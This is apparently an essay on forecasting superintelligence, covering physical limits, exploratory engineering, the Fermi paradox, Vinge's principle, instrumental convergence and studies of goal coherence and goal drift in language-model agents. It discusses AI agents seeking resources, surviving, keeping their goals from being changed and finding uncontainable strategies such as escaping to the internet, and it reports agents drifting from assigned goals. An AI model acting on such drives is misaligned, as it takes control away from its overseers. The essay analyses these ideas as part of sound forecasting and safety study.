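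The 1982 proof that unknown quantum states cannot be copied, another of Nielsen's examples, depends on the linearity of quantum mechanics. If a machine turns state A into two As and state B into two Bs, then it must turn a superposition of A and B into a superposition of "two As" and "two Bs". Measuring that output would give two As or two Bs. Two real copies could also give one A and one B, because each would be in the superposition separately, so the machine has failed to copy the state. The proof does not rule out copying ordinary data, including an upload stored as bits, so it would matter to a posthuman only if its mind depended on unknown quantum states.

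Other limits come from mathematics. No algorithm can classify all topological spaces, for instance, and some solvable problems take too long to solve. Nielsen cited Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a network of logic gates from a short description of the network. The description can be short even for a huge network, because 200 bits are enough to number 10⁶⁰ gates. Theorists have proved that no ordinary algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the description's length.

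Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers, but theorists have not proved that case, though they expect it to hold. They have proved that no efficient quantum computer can solve a harder problem, deciding whether two text-search patterns match exactly the same strings when the patterns may include an instruction to repeat a part twice. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1972 that the memory this requires grows exponentially with the length of the patterns, which is more than an efficient quantum computer can use.

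These results concern the hardest cases, and a superintelligence might only need to solve easy ones or find a good approximation. Nielsen admitted that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social and political institutions would develop.

### Exploratory engineering

Theory can also show what future devices could do. By July 1998 physicists understood a good deal about quantum computers "without having any such computers", as Hanson (1998) remarked in *Re: The Singularity*, an email replying to Nielsen. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had already developed this kind of reasoning into a method, which he called exploratory engineering. He applied it to machines built atom by atom in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), and then in a book, *Nanosystems*.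 In a passage Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler says the method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the "time-bound consequences of human actions".

Exploratory engineers start only from mature, well-verified physics, a rule that the computer scientist Nick Szabo states in *Theoretical Applied Science*. This rule excludes devices such as wormholes.

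The next step is to design something and calculate how it would perform. Ordinary engineers want the best product they can make at the price, but an exploratory engineer can choose a worse design because its behaviour is easier to calculate, and can leave very wide safety margins. If the estimate of a part's strength could be wrong by a factor of three, the design might load the part to a tenth of its estimated strength.

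The engineer then concludes that a device at least this good is possible. This sets a lower bound on what future technology could do, while physical laws set an upper bound. The engineer does not predict when or whether anyone will build the device. A failed design does not show that the goal is impossible, because a different design might work.

The standard example is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who studied rockets. In 1903 he published the equation

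v = u ln(m₀ / m₁),

where v is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at the start and m₁ is its mass when the fuel has gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so each tonne that reaches orbit requires about 8.5 tonnes at launch. Gunpowder gives at most about 1, and the figure rises to 12,000 tonnes. Liquid fuel therefore looked feasible and gunpowder did not, although nobody could yet build the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's explanation: engineers lacked the means to make large aerospace vehicles, but they understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures.

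Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that Tsiolkovsky was 41 years ahead of the first rocket to reach space. It also credits the writer Arthur C. Clarke with describing, about 19 years early, how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around almost the whole world. Clarke got the orbits right but expected crews to live on board, because he could use physics to calculate the height of the orbit but not to predict how small and reliable electronics would become. Epoch AI concedes that it selected these successes and that a full list that included all the failed attempts might look "far less rosy".

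Drexler's predictions about his own subject, molecular machines, have fared less well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was once convinced by Drexler's vision, writes on his web page *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026) that molecular technology exists and keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". Even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up doing something closer to chemistry than to rigid machinery. The machines may still be possible. The physicist Richard Jones, who favours designs modelled on cell biology, sees difficulties with Drexler's proposals but writes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that they "do not obviously break physical laws".

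So Drexler may be right about what is possible even though the field went another way. His designs are a poor guide to when technologies will arrive, and he has warned against reading them as a schedule. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for CO2 emissions*, the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown". In the comments on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader calls his long-term predictions extremely poor, and another replies that Drexler has almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive. Leaving out dates protects him from error, but it also makes his claims about what is possible almost impossible to refute, even though they could still be confirmed.

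Epoch AI proposes applying the method to the work of future AI systems. The forecaster defines a technology and estimates how long an assumed workforce of AI systems would take to develop it. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build the technology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones could too, even if nobody can model how they think. The inference covers only ability, and the smarter systems might still succeed if the expert-level ones would fail.

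### Landauer's limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states, and erasing the bit leaves the cell in the same state whichever one it was in before. The cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb heat of at least

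E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this gives

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One watt is one joule a second, so it allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. With 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, a computer at this temperature could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Landauer's limit allows a being at room temperature to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second per watt. The limit doesn't cap logical operations, because a computer can carry them out without erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so someone who sees a 0 can't tell which pair went in. A gate that also outputs its inputs loses nothing and can be run backwards.

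Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The computer records every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the whole computation in reverse, which clears the record without erasing it. There is no minimum amount of heat per operation, but the method needs extra time and memory, and a real machine would also have to work slowly to limit friction and similar losses.

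The forecaster therefore has to state the assumptions with the result, for example, that a computer at 300 K that erases n bits a second produces at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ × n watts of heat. Cooling the computer to 3 K lowers this minimum a hundredfold, though refrigeration also takes energy unless the surroundings are already that cold. A weaker bound applies even with reversible computing. A being with finite memory that keeps taking in unpredictable information must eventually erase old information as fast as new information arrives, and this erasure produces at least the heat set by Landauer's limit.

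In a 1998 email headed *Re: MEDIA*, Nielsen asked what would happen after 2020, when components would be the size of atoms and dissipate about kT joules per operation if Moore's law continued until then. He added that there might be ways around the obvious limits. Chips have not come close to the energy limit. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, uses up to 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses about 240 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. Even if each operation erased ten thousand bits, the chip would use 24,000 times the minimum. Growth trends do run into limits, but engineers may run out of money or ideas long before they reach this limit.

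### Limits that people got wrong

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke described two ways that technology forecasters fail. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. In a *failure of imagination*, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't consider that they might exist.

One of Clarke's examples of failed nerve was A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Ernest Rutherford. In 1926 Bickerton told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that shooting something at the Moon was a foolish idea. He calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, but a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, releases less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not escape the Earth even with nothing else to carry.

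Bickerton's arithmetic was right, but he had assumed that every gram of fuel must escape. A rocket leaves its burnt fuel behind, and the energy goes into speeding up what remains. By Tsiolkovsky's equation, if all of nitroglycerine's energy went into the speed of the exhaust, a rocket weighing about 24 tonnes at launch could send one tonne away from the Earth, ignoring air resistance and the weight of tanks. Hydrogen and oxygen release more than twice as much energy per gram. Bickerton had mistaken a limit on one way of using fuel for a limit on all of them. Someone who ignores reversible computing makes a similar mistake by treating the limit on erasing information as a limit on all computation.

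The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* calls it an error to confuse the limits of one's technology with the limits of the possible, but adds that physical limits are real. It says it is a good bet that nobody will build a faster-than-light spacecraft, an antigravity machine or a cable twice as strong as diamond. The bet against the spacecraft is safer than the one against the cable, because relativity applies to every spacecraft, while setting a limit on cable strength requires some knowledge of every material that anyone could make.

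Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's future has the same weakness. In 1862 he argued that the Sun could not support life on Earth for many million years longer, because gravitational contraction, the best source of energy he knew, would run out. He was wrong by a factor of hundreds because nobody had discovered nuclear fusion. But by making an exception for "sources now unknown to us", he avoided Clarke's failure of imagination and told his readers what sort of discovery would overturn the estimate.

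An obvious objection is that people have wrongly believed their physics complete before. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics seemed to be firmly established. Within eleven years physicists had discovered radioactivity, introduced the quantum and published special relativity. *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"*, a 1997 mailing list post, quotes a message conceding that today's limits also depend on current understanding and might disappear with future physics and mathematics.

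The objection has some force, but those discoveries mainly removed limits like Kelvin's, which depended on a list of known energy sources. Conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics still hold. Relativity added a limit on the speed of signals, and quantum mechanics added the limit on copying. New knowledge more often reveals unfamiliar ways of doing things within the old laws. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an air conditioner, a sketch of which someone from the eleventh century would not understand. Yet air conditioners break no law of thermodynamics.

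Still, this is itself an extrapolation from a few scientific revolutions, and a superintelligence might experiment under untested conditions. A forecaster can reasonably be very confident in a law that covers every process and has survived several revolutions, but should be much less confident in a limit inferred from a list of the known ways to do something.

### Limits too loose to use

A correct limit can be useless for making decisions. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. No government or company would act differently if the true figure were 10¹¹⁰. The limit rules out infinite computation, but almost everything people hope for or fear from superintelligence would require far less computation than the limit allows.

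A looser-sounding limit can be more useful when present actions affect the outcome. The Foresight Institute points out that much of the genetic information in living things came from millions of events that nobody can model or recreate. Once the atoms that carried this information have scattered, even very advanced technology seems unable to recover it. Future machines might recover a complete set of genes from dry skin and bones, but only if those remains still exist. Someone who expects superintelligence to restore extinct species therefore has a reason to store tissue samples now.

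### A colonisation wave near the speed of light

Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, spreading through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought people could predict this with reasonable confidence. Some of the claims in this prediction are much better supported than others.

Nothing can travel faster than light. A wave that starts from Earth can therefore travel at most 1,000 light-years in 1,000 years, and the volume it reaches can grow no faster than the cube of the time.

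Exploratory engineering supports the claim that such a wave is possible. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, about the energy of a 3-megaton bomb. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, enough in principle to launch 27 million tonnes at that speed. According to Epoch AI, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg used a 1980s design for a self-copying probe and a procedure for dismantling planets for material to argue that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. However, nobody has built a self-copying probe or kept a machine working through such a journey.

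Whether a superintelligence would start the wave depends on its motives. Bostrom's prediction holds only if it wants more matter and energy than one star system offers, or wants to keep others from taking them. Nielsen doubted that great intelligence brings a wish to dominate, remarking that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. The speed of light also gives a fast mind a reason to stay home. A message to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years, which would feel like more than eight million years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

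If there are many independent superintelligences, the wave would start even if only one of them wanted to expand. If a single one controls all the spacecraft, the prediction depends on its goals alone. A more defensible version would be that if a superintelligence wants as much matter as it can get, and if probes can survive the journey, it will expand at close to its maximum speed, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year.

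### What the empty sky shows

If such waves are possible and attractive, we might expect another civilisation to have started one already. Enrico Fermi is said to have asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was, and the lack of visible signs of aliens in such a large and old universe became known as the Fermi paradox. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom thought their colonisation would be hard to miss. By 1998 Vinge thought that intelligent species destroying themselves explained the lack of signs better than the singularity did.

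A short calculation shows how much the silence can tell a forecaster. Let E be the claim that advanced civilisations expand in a way we would notice, and suppose the forecaster begins by giving E a probability of one half. Let q be the probability that at least one other civilisation arose early enough and near enough for its expansion to be visible by now. If E is true, we would see nothing with probability 1 − q. If E is false, we would see nothing in any case. By Bayes' rule,

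P(E | silence) = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

The probability of E falls from 50 to about 9 per cent if q = 0.9, but only to 47 per cent if q = 0.1. The silence is therefore strong evidence against expansion only for someone already confident that others arose.

Few people have grounds for such confidence. Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2018 that estimates of how often life and intelligence arise are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, which leaves a substantial chance that we are alone. Armstrong and Sandberg's result moves q in the opposite direction, because if probes can travel between galaxies, visitors could have come from millions of galaxies as well as our own.

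A fast wave would also give little warning. If one set out from a million light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, light from its departure would reach us only about 10,000 years before the wave did. And if colonisers use up the places where new civilisations might have evolved, any civilisation that wonders about the silence will be in a region that no wave has reached. Even a forecaster convinced that the silence means something can't tell from it whether advanced beings are unable to expand, unwilling to, or already extinct.

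## Predicting what a more intelligent agent achieves, not what it does

Physical laws limit what a future being could do, and what it would do within those limits depends on its goals. If we know an agent's goal and know that the agent is good at reaching it, we can often predict the result without being able to predict the steps. For example, a chess player facing a strong computer can expect to lose without knowing which moves the computer will make.

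### Vinge's principle

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, people cannot predict the exact moves of an agent more intelligent than themselves in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves in their heads when they built a program that played better than they did. The principle doesn't apply to simple games like noughts and crosses, where a person who knows the basic strategy can always at least draw, however intelligent the opponent.

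A reader of the Arbital page objects that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper. This is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so a person who spent one second on each position would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its play. The principle is about what forecasters can work out in time with their own minds. Another computer could run a copy of the program, but nobody can copy a program that doesn't exist yet.

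If AI systems design their own more capable successors, each generation will face the same difficulty. It will have to approve the next generation's design without knowing exactly what those systems will perceive, think or do.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the principle into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
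2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", so "accurately" in the first line must apply to every decision. Even if nobody can predict every decision, it may still be possible to predict most of them. A club player watching a grandmaster will guess many of the moves, since some are forced and others are routine.

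The second line holds if the prediction comes early enough to act on. The third is weaker, because people can match someone's decisions without being as smart. A pupil who copies from an answer key gives the same answers as the mathematician who wrote it. Someone who could run a copy of the superintelligence, or who had been told its plans, could predict its decisions without being able to come up with them. The fourth line depends on the definition of superintelligence. Many authors require it to outperform people in *nearly* every domain, and the proof does not apply to the remaining domains.

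The proof therefore shows that nobody can exactly predict all of a superintelligence's decisions by unaided thought. Yampolskiy mostly claims no more than this. He writes that unpredictability limits how well statistical analysis can work, but does not imply that "better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible".

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow, because a guarantee of safety need not specify each action. If a chess program always picks from a list of legal moves, its programmer can be certain that the next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. But engineers might be able to prove that a particular program behaves as intended, especially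 if they designed it with the proof in mind. Whether they could do so for a superintelligence is an open question.

### Vingean uncertainty

Chess players can calculate how confident to be about a result. Under the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A player who faces an opponent rated 800 points higher can expect to score about one point in a hundred games, yet may have no idea what the opponent's next move will be. Being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of the outcome is known as Vingean uncertainty.

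This seems paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a forecaster, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. Suppose also that a second machine picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The forecaster makes the same prediction about each machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose.

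This is because the forecaster can't follow the consequences of each move to the end of the game. Someone who could do that would already know which moves were good. For everyone else, Deep Blue's choice of a move is evidence that the move is good. A strange move by Deep Blue should therefore worry its opponent, while a strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

Yudkowsky, who did much to develop this idea, once held a view closer to Vinge's wall. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that people's expectations come from evolution, large-scale physics and game theory among mortals, and that none of these would survive. By 2008 he was writing of a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" (quoted by Yampolskiy).

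Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the idea on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer to *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* is "In some respects, but not in every respect." They could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, for example, but they would confidently expect it to beat them. Likewise, they argue, the smarter an AI system acting in the real world is, the harder it will be to predict exactly what it does, and the easier it will be to predict that it gets what it was aiming for.

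### What the world may lack

The chess forecast works because three conditions hold. The forecaster knows the machine's goal, since its programmers built it to win. The forecaster also knows the rules, and so knows what counts as a win and that neither player can win by simply adding a queen to the board. Finally, the results of thousands of past games show the gap in skill.

A forecaster of superintelligence may have none of this. Nobody has a record of games between superintelligences and people, and a lead in one activity does not measure a lead in another. Skill also matters less in many situations than in chess. No amount of intelligence helps at a fair roulette wheel, and the Elo formula does not apply if the weaker player starts with an extra queen. The agent might also want something that physics rules out, such as sending a signal faster than light.

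Predicting what a very capable agent will achieve depends mostly on predicting its goal. If an agent pursues an outcome with probability g, and succeeds with probability s when it does, the probability of the outcome is g × s, ignoring the chance that it happens anyway. When g is 0.3, raising s from 0.91 to 0.99 raises the result only from 0.27 to 0.30. Raising g to 0.6 doubles the result for any given s.

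Bostrom suggested in 1998 that forecasters could work out the first superintelligence's goal by studying its creators, who he reasoned would decide its values unless they made a serious mistake. There may be only a few values that such people are likely to hold. Each defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued, and the world would probably settle into one of these states. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew the value might find it hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would maximise it.

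The exception for mistakes is a larger problem, because the creators' values are a good guide only if the creators know how to build them in. Developers of current AI systems shape goals indirectly, through training, and cannot reliably check which goals resulted.

### Instrumental convergence

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's final goal may still be able to predict its intermediate ones. In another passage Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital's contributors imagine finding a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they were there to carry electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Their examples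 include gaining resources, surviving, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals from being changed.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an agent has one of ten final goals, all equally likely, and that more energy would make nine of them easier to achieve. Each goal has a probability of only 0.1, but the probability that extra energy would help the agent is 0.9. A forecaster who knows almost nothing else about the agent can therefore still predict that extra energy would probably help it.

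However, an agent will seek energy only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. An agent whose goal is to win one chess game in the next hour has little reason to build a power station. The forecaster also needs a reason to treat the ten goals as equally likely, since the people who train an agent might choose a goal that requires few resources.

Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. He adds that these goals might all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. The claim that all such agents will converge is too strong, because an agent whose final goal was to switch itself off would not try to survive, and one that wanted to use as little energy as possible would not collect it. Such goals may be rare, but they show that convergence is a tendency that depends on the goals agents have.

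### Evidence on whether AI systems have coherent goals

All of these predictions assume that the agent pursues something consistently. If capable systems tend to change direction at random, knowing their goals at one moment will be little help in predicting what they bring about. Researchers have started to test this assumption on large language models, AI systems that learn mainly from text and can answer questions or carry out tasks.

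Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concluded that larger language models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The rate fell as models grew, to below 1 per cent in the largest. A utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, also represented the preferences of larger models better.

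Testing a model on a fixed list of choices may miss incoherence that appears when the options change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and used an AI model to write weaker and stronger versions of each, producing 100 "ladders" of seven versions ordered from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a coherent model prefers an outcome to an alternative, improving that outcome should not weaken the preference.

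Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step comparisons passed this test. When the models compared two versions directly, they identified the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Letting a model reason before it answered often helped, but larger models did not consistently do better.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
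| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of its family) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict, because a single small dip between neighbouring versions counts as a failure. But it also passes a model that ignores the differences between versions and always chooses the ladder's outcome or always rejects it. Opus 4.6 had notably flat results, which may partly explain its high score. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the models' choices mostly shifted in the right direction as the versions improved, so the models' preferences seem to be roughly ordered but inconsistent in fine comparisons.

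Stated preferences may not match what a system does when it works on a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied performance instead, by splitting models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They took at least 30 samples per question for most tasks, which included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their main models were Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025.

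Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent ones on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

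Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more predictable overall. A model with a bias² of 0.08 and a variance of 0.02, for example, has an error-incoherence of 20 per cent. If its successor has 0.01 of each, the share rises to 50 per cent, although the variance has halved and the total error has fallen by four fifths. A forecaster could predict the successor's results more confidently. The researchers also caution that their tasks had well-specified targets. They expect that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, consistent errors from that source will dominate as the system becomes more capable.

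Other experiments test whether an agent keeps to a goal it has been given. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of "goal drift", exposed agents to competing goals over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). All the agents tended to drift more under pressure and in long tasks that required them to adapt, though the amount of drift varied greatly between agents of different capability levels. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Most recent models kept to the goal under pressure, but they often continued the drift when the experimenters gave them a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

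*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such experiments can confuse ability with motivation, because an agent that fails to reach a goal may be unable to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by using subtasks to measure what each model can do, then checking how fully the model uses those abilities in a larger task. Most models fell short of what they could have achieved.

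Forecasters therefore can't assume that more capable systems will have more coherent goals, but the experiments don't show that future systems will be incoherent either. Developers have a commercial reason to train agents that finish what they start, and Ajayi and colleagues propose using their own measure as a training signal. A superintelligence's coherence may depend largely on what its developers reward.

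### Strategies nobody would think of

Even if an agent's goal is known and stable, people may not be able to think of every strategy open to it, in which case the agent is *cognitively uncontainable*. In the weaker form, they could recognise a strategy as good once they saw it, as grandmasters often can with a computer's surprising move. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they would not expect the strategy to work even if they saw the plan beforehand. The eleventh-century observer, for example, would not expect an air conditioner to work after seeing a sketch of it.

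Arbital points out that an AI system less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching among possibilities they find difficult to explore. Simple rules don't guarantee containment either, because even a simple game is played in a complex world. A machine playing noughts and crosses might find a way to send radio signals, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

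Yampolskiy collects arguments from Arbital for and against expecting strong uncontainability. One argument for it is that people know little about some domains, such as human psychology. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth. The argument against it is that people know some domains well. For example, however clever an agent is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold by chemical reactions alone.

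Uncontainability makes predictions of failure less reliable than predictions of success. We can expect an agent to reach its goal without knowing how, but to be confident that it will fail, we need a law that rules out every method. For example, we can be confident that no one will turn lead into gold by chemistry, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another.

### Goldfish, universal explainers and insects

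Vinge's comparison between humans and goldfish implies that people could not understand superintelligences well enough even to identify their goals. Hanson replied that people can think abstractly and goldfish can't. He based this on theories of language, logic and computation, which distinguish sharply between systems that can express almost any claim and systems confined to a narrow range. People also pool their abilities, so a group can manage something too complex for any one of its members.

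In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. Other minds may be faster or have more memory, but he argues that people can use computers to make up the difference.

Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain’t What It Used to Be*, see no reason to assume that people can understand every language in which a theory could be stated. A science that explained human behaviour might be as far beyond human understanding as an experimenter's theory of maze-running is beyond the rat's.

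Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because understanding how an agent works doesn't guarantee being able to predict what it does. A patient person could follow any of Deep Blue's calculations, but its moves still surprised people.

Prediction also doesn't always require understanding. Finney held that ants can predict some of what humans do, and he extended the point to other insects. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time. Evolution has given these insects behaviour that works as a simple model of humans. The model covers only what matters to the insect, but within those limits it often succeeds. People might similarly predict some things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

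The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because insects evolved to flee from large animals over many generations in which those that did not flee died, and people have had no such experience with superintelligence. Fleeing also does not protect insects when humans do something new. Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust covered the American West in the 1870s, but the species was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because farmers had ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs.

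### Whether intelligent control makes the world less predictable

Ćirković and Walker argue that the course of the universe will become harder to predict as technology advances, because intelligent beings will be able to affect more of the universe, and whatever they can affect is less predictable than what they can't.

Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945, astronomers forecast that it would pass closest to the Sun on 9 February 1986, 41 years later. They now forecast the next such passage for 28 July 2061. Ćirković and Walker were also writing 41 years before the forecast date, but they had less confidence in the newer forecast, even though today's instruments are better. By 2061 many countries and companies will be able to knock a comet off course, and somebody might do it. They find the same problem in climate forecasts, which vary more with assumptions about society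 than with the choice of physical model.

They expect the problem to become far worse if people create "Noetic beings", whose intellects would exceed ours as ours exceed those of apes. Such beings would have more power to rearrange the universe, and understanding them might require sciences that do not exist yet, just as nobody could have studied economics before there were economies.

The argument might seem to undermine itself, since it is a prediction about the distant future. Ćirković and Walker reply that they predict only a general decline in predictive accuracy, so some predictions could still be accurate. They compare this to a weather forecaster saying that the weather will soon be harder to forecast. The defence is fair, but it limits their conclusion, because they accept that vague predictions may still succeed.

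The weaker premise is that intelligent influence reduces predictability. The evidence offered for it is that social scientists have a worse record of prediction than natural scientists. But people often use their control to make things more predictable. The temperature of a heated room varies less than the temperature outside, and a dam can keep a river from flooding a town. Someone who knows what the controller wants can predict the controlled quantity better than before, as Vingean uncertainty leads us to expect. The premise is more plausible when the controllers' goals are unknown or in conflict, although theories of competition may help when they conflict.

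The same technology that makes the comet's return less certain could make other events in the sky easier to predict. In 1910, astronomers who found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth could have forecast the collision from its orbit alone. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. If astronomers now found a small asteroid due to hit a city in 2061, they could reasonably forecast that it would miss. They could do so without knowing how engineers would deflect it, because almost everyone would want the deflection to succeed and the engineers would have decades to prepare.

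## Choosing theories and historical comparisons that might still hold

A forecaster who knows little about a future being's goals can borrow theories from economics, psychology and biology. Scientists developed those theories by studying humans and other living things, so some will not apply to anything else. People sleep for about a third of their lives because of their biology, so a machine wouldn't necessarily sleep. But the rule that prices tend to rise when a good becomes scarce requires only that buyers want the good and can't all have as much as they like. Natural selection doesn't even require goals, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without wanting anything.

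Many findings are harder to sort. For example, office workers tend to get more done if they take breaks. This may be a quirk of the human body, or any mind that does long and varied work may need something similar.

### Hanson's world of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed forecast built on borrowed theories. In a talk about the book, Hanson said that "we can use theory to study the future", in reply to intellectuals, who often say that nobody can study the future because it has left no artefacts.

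Hanson calls an upload an *em*, short for emulation. Engineers scan a person's brain and reproduce its connections on a fast computer, creating a mind with the same habits and style of thought. Hanson assumes that ems will be cheap and that their owners can copy them and run them at different speeds. He also assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganise them, beyond a limited set of tweaks, and that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. He then applies one standard theory after another. Where theory leaves a choice open, he picks the most likely or simplest option, such as competitive markets with little regulation.

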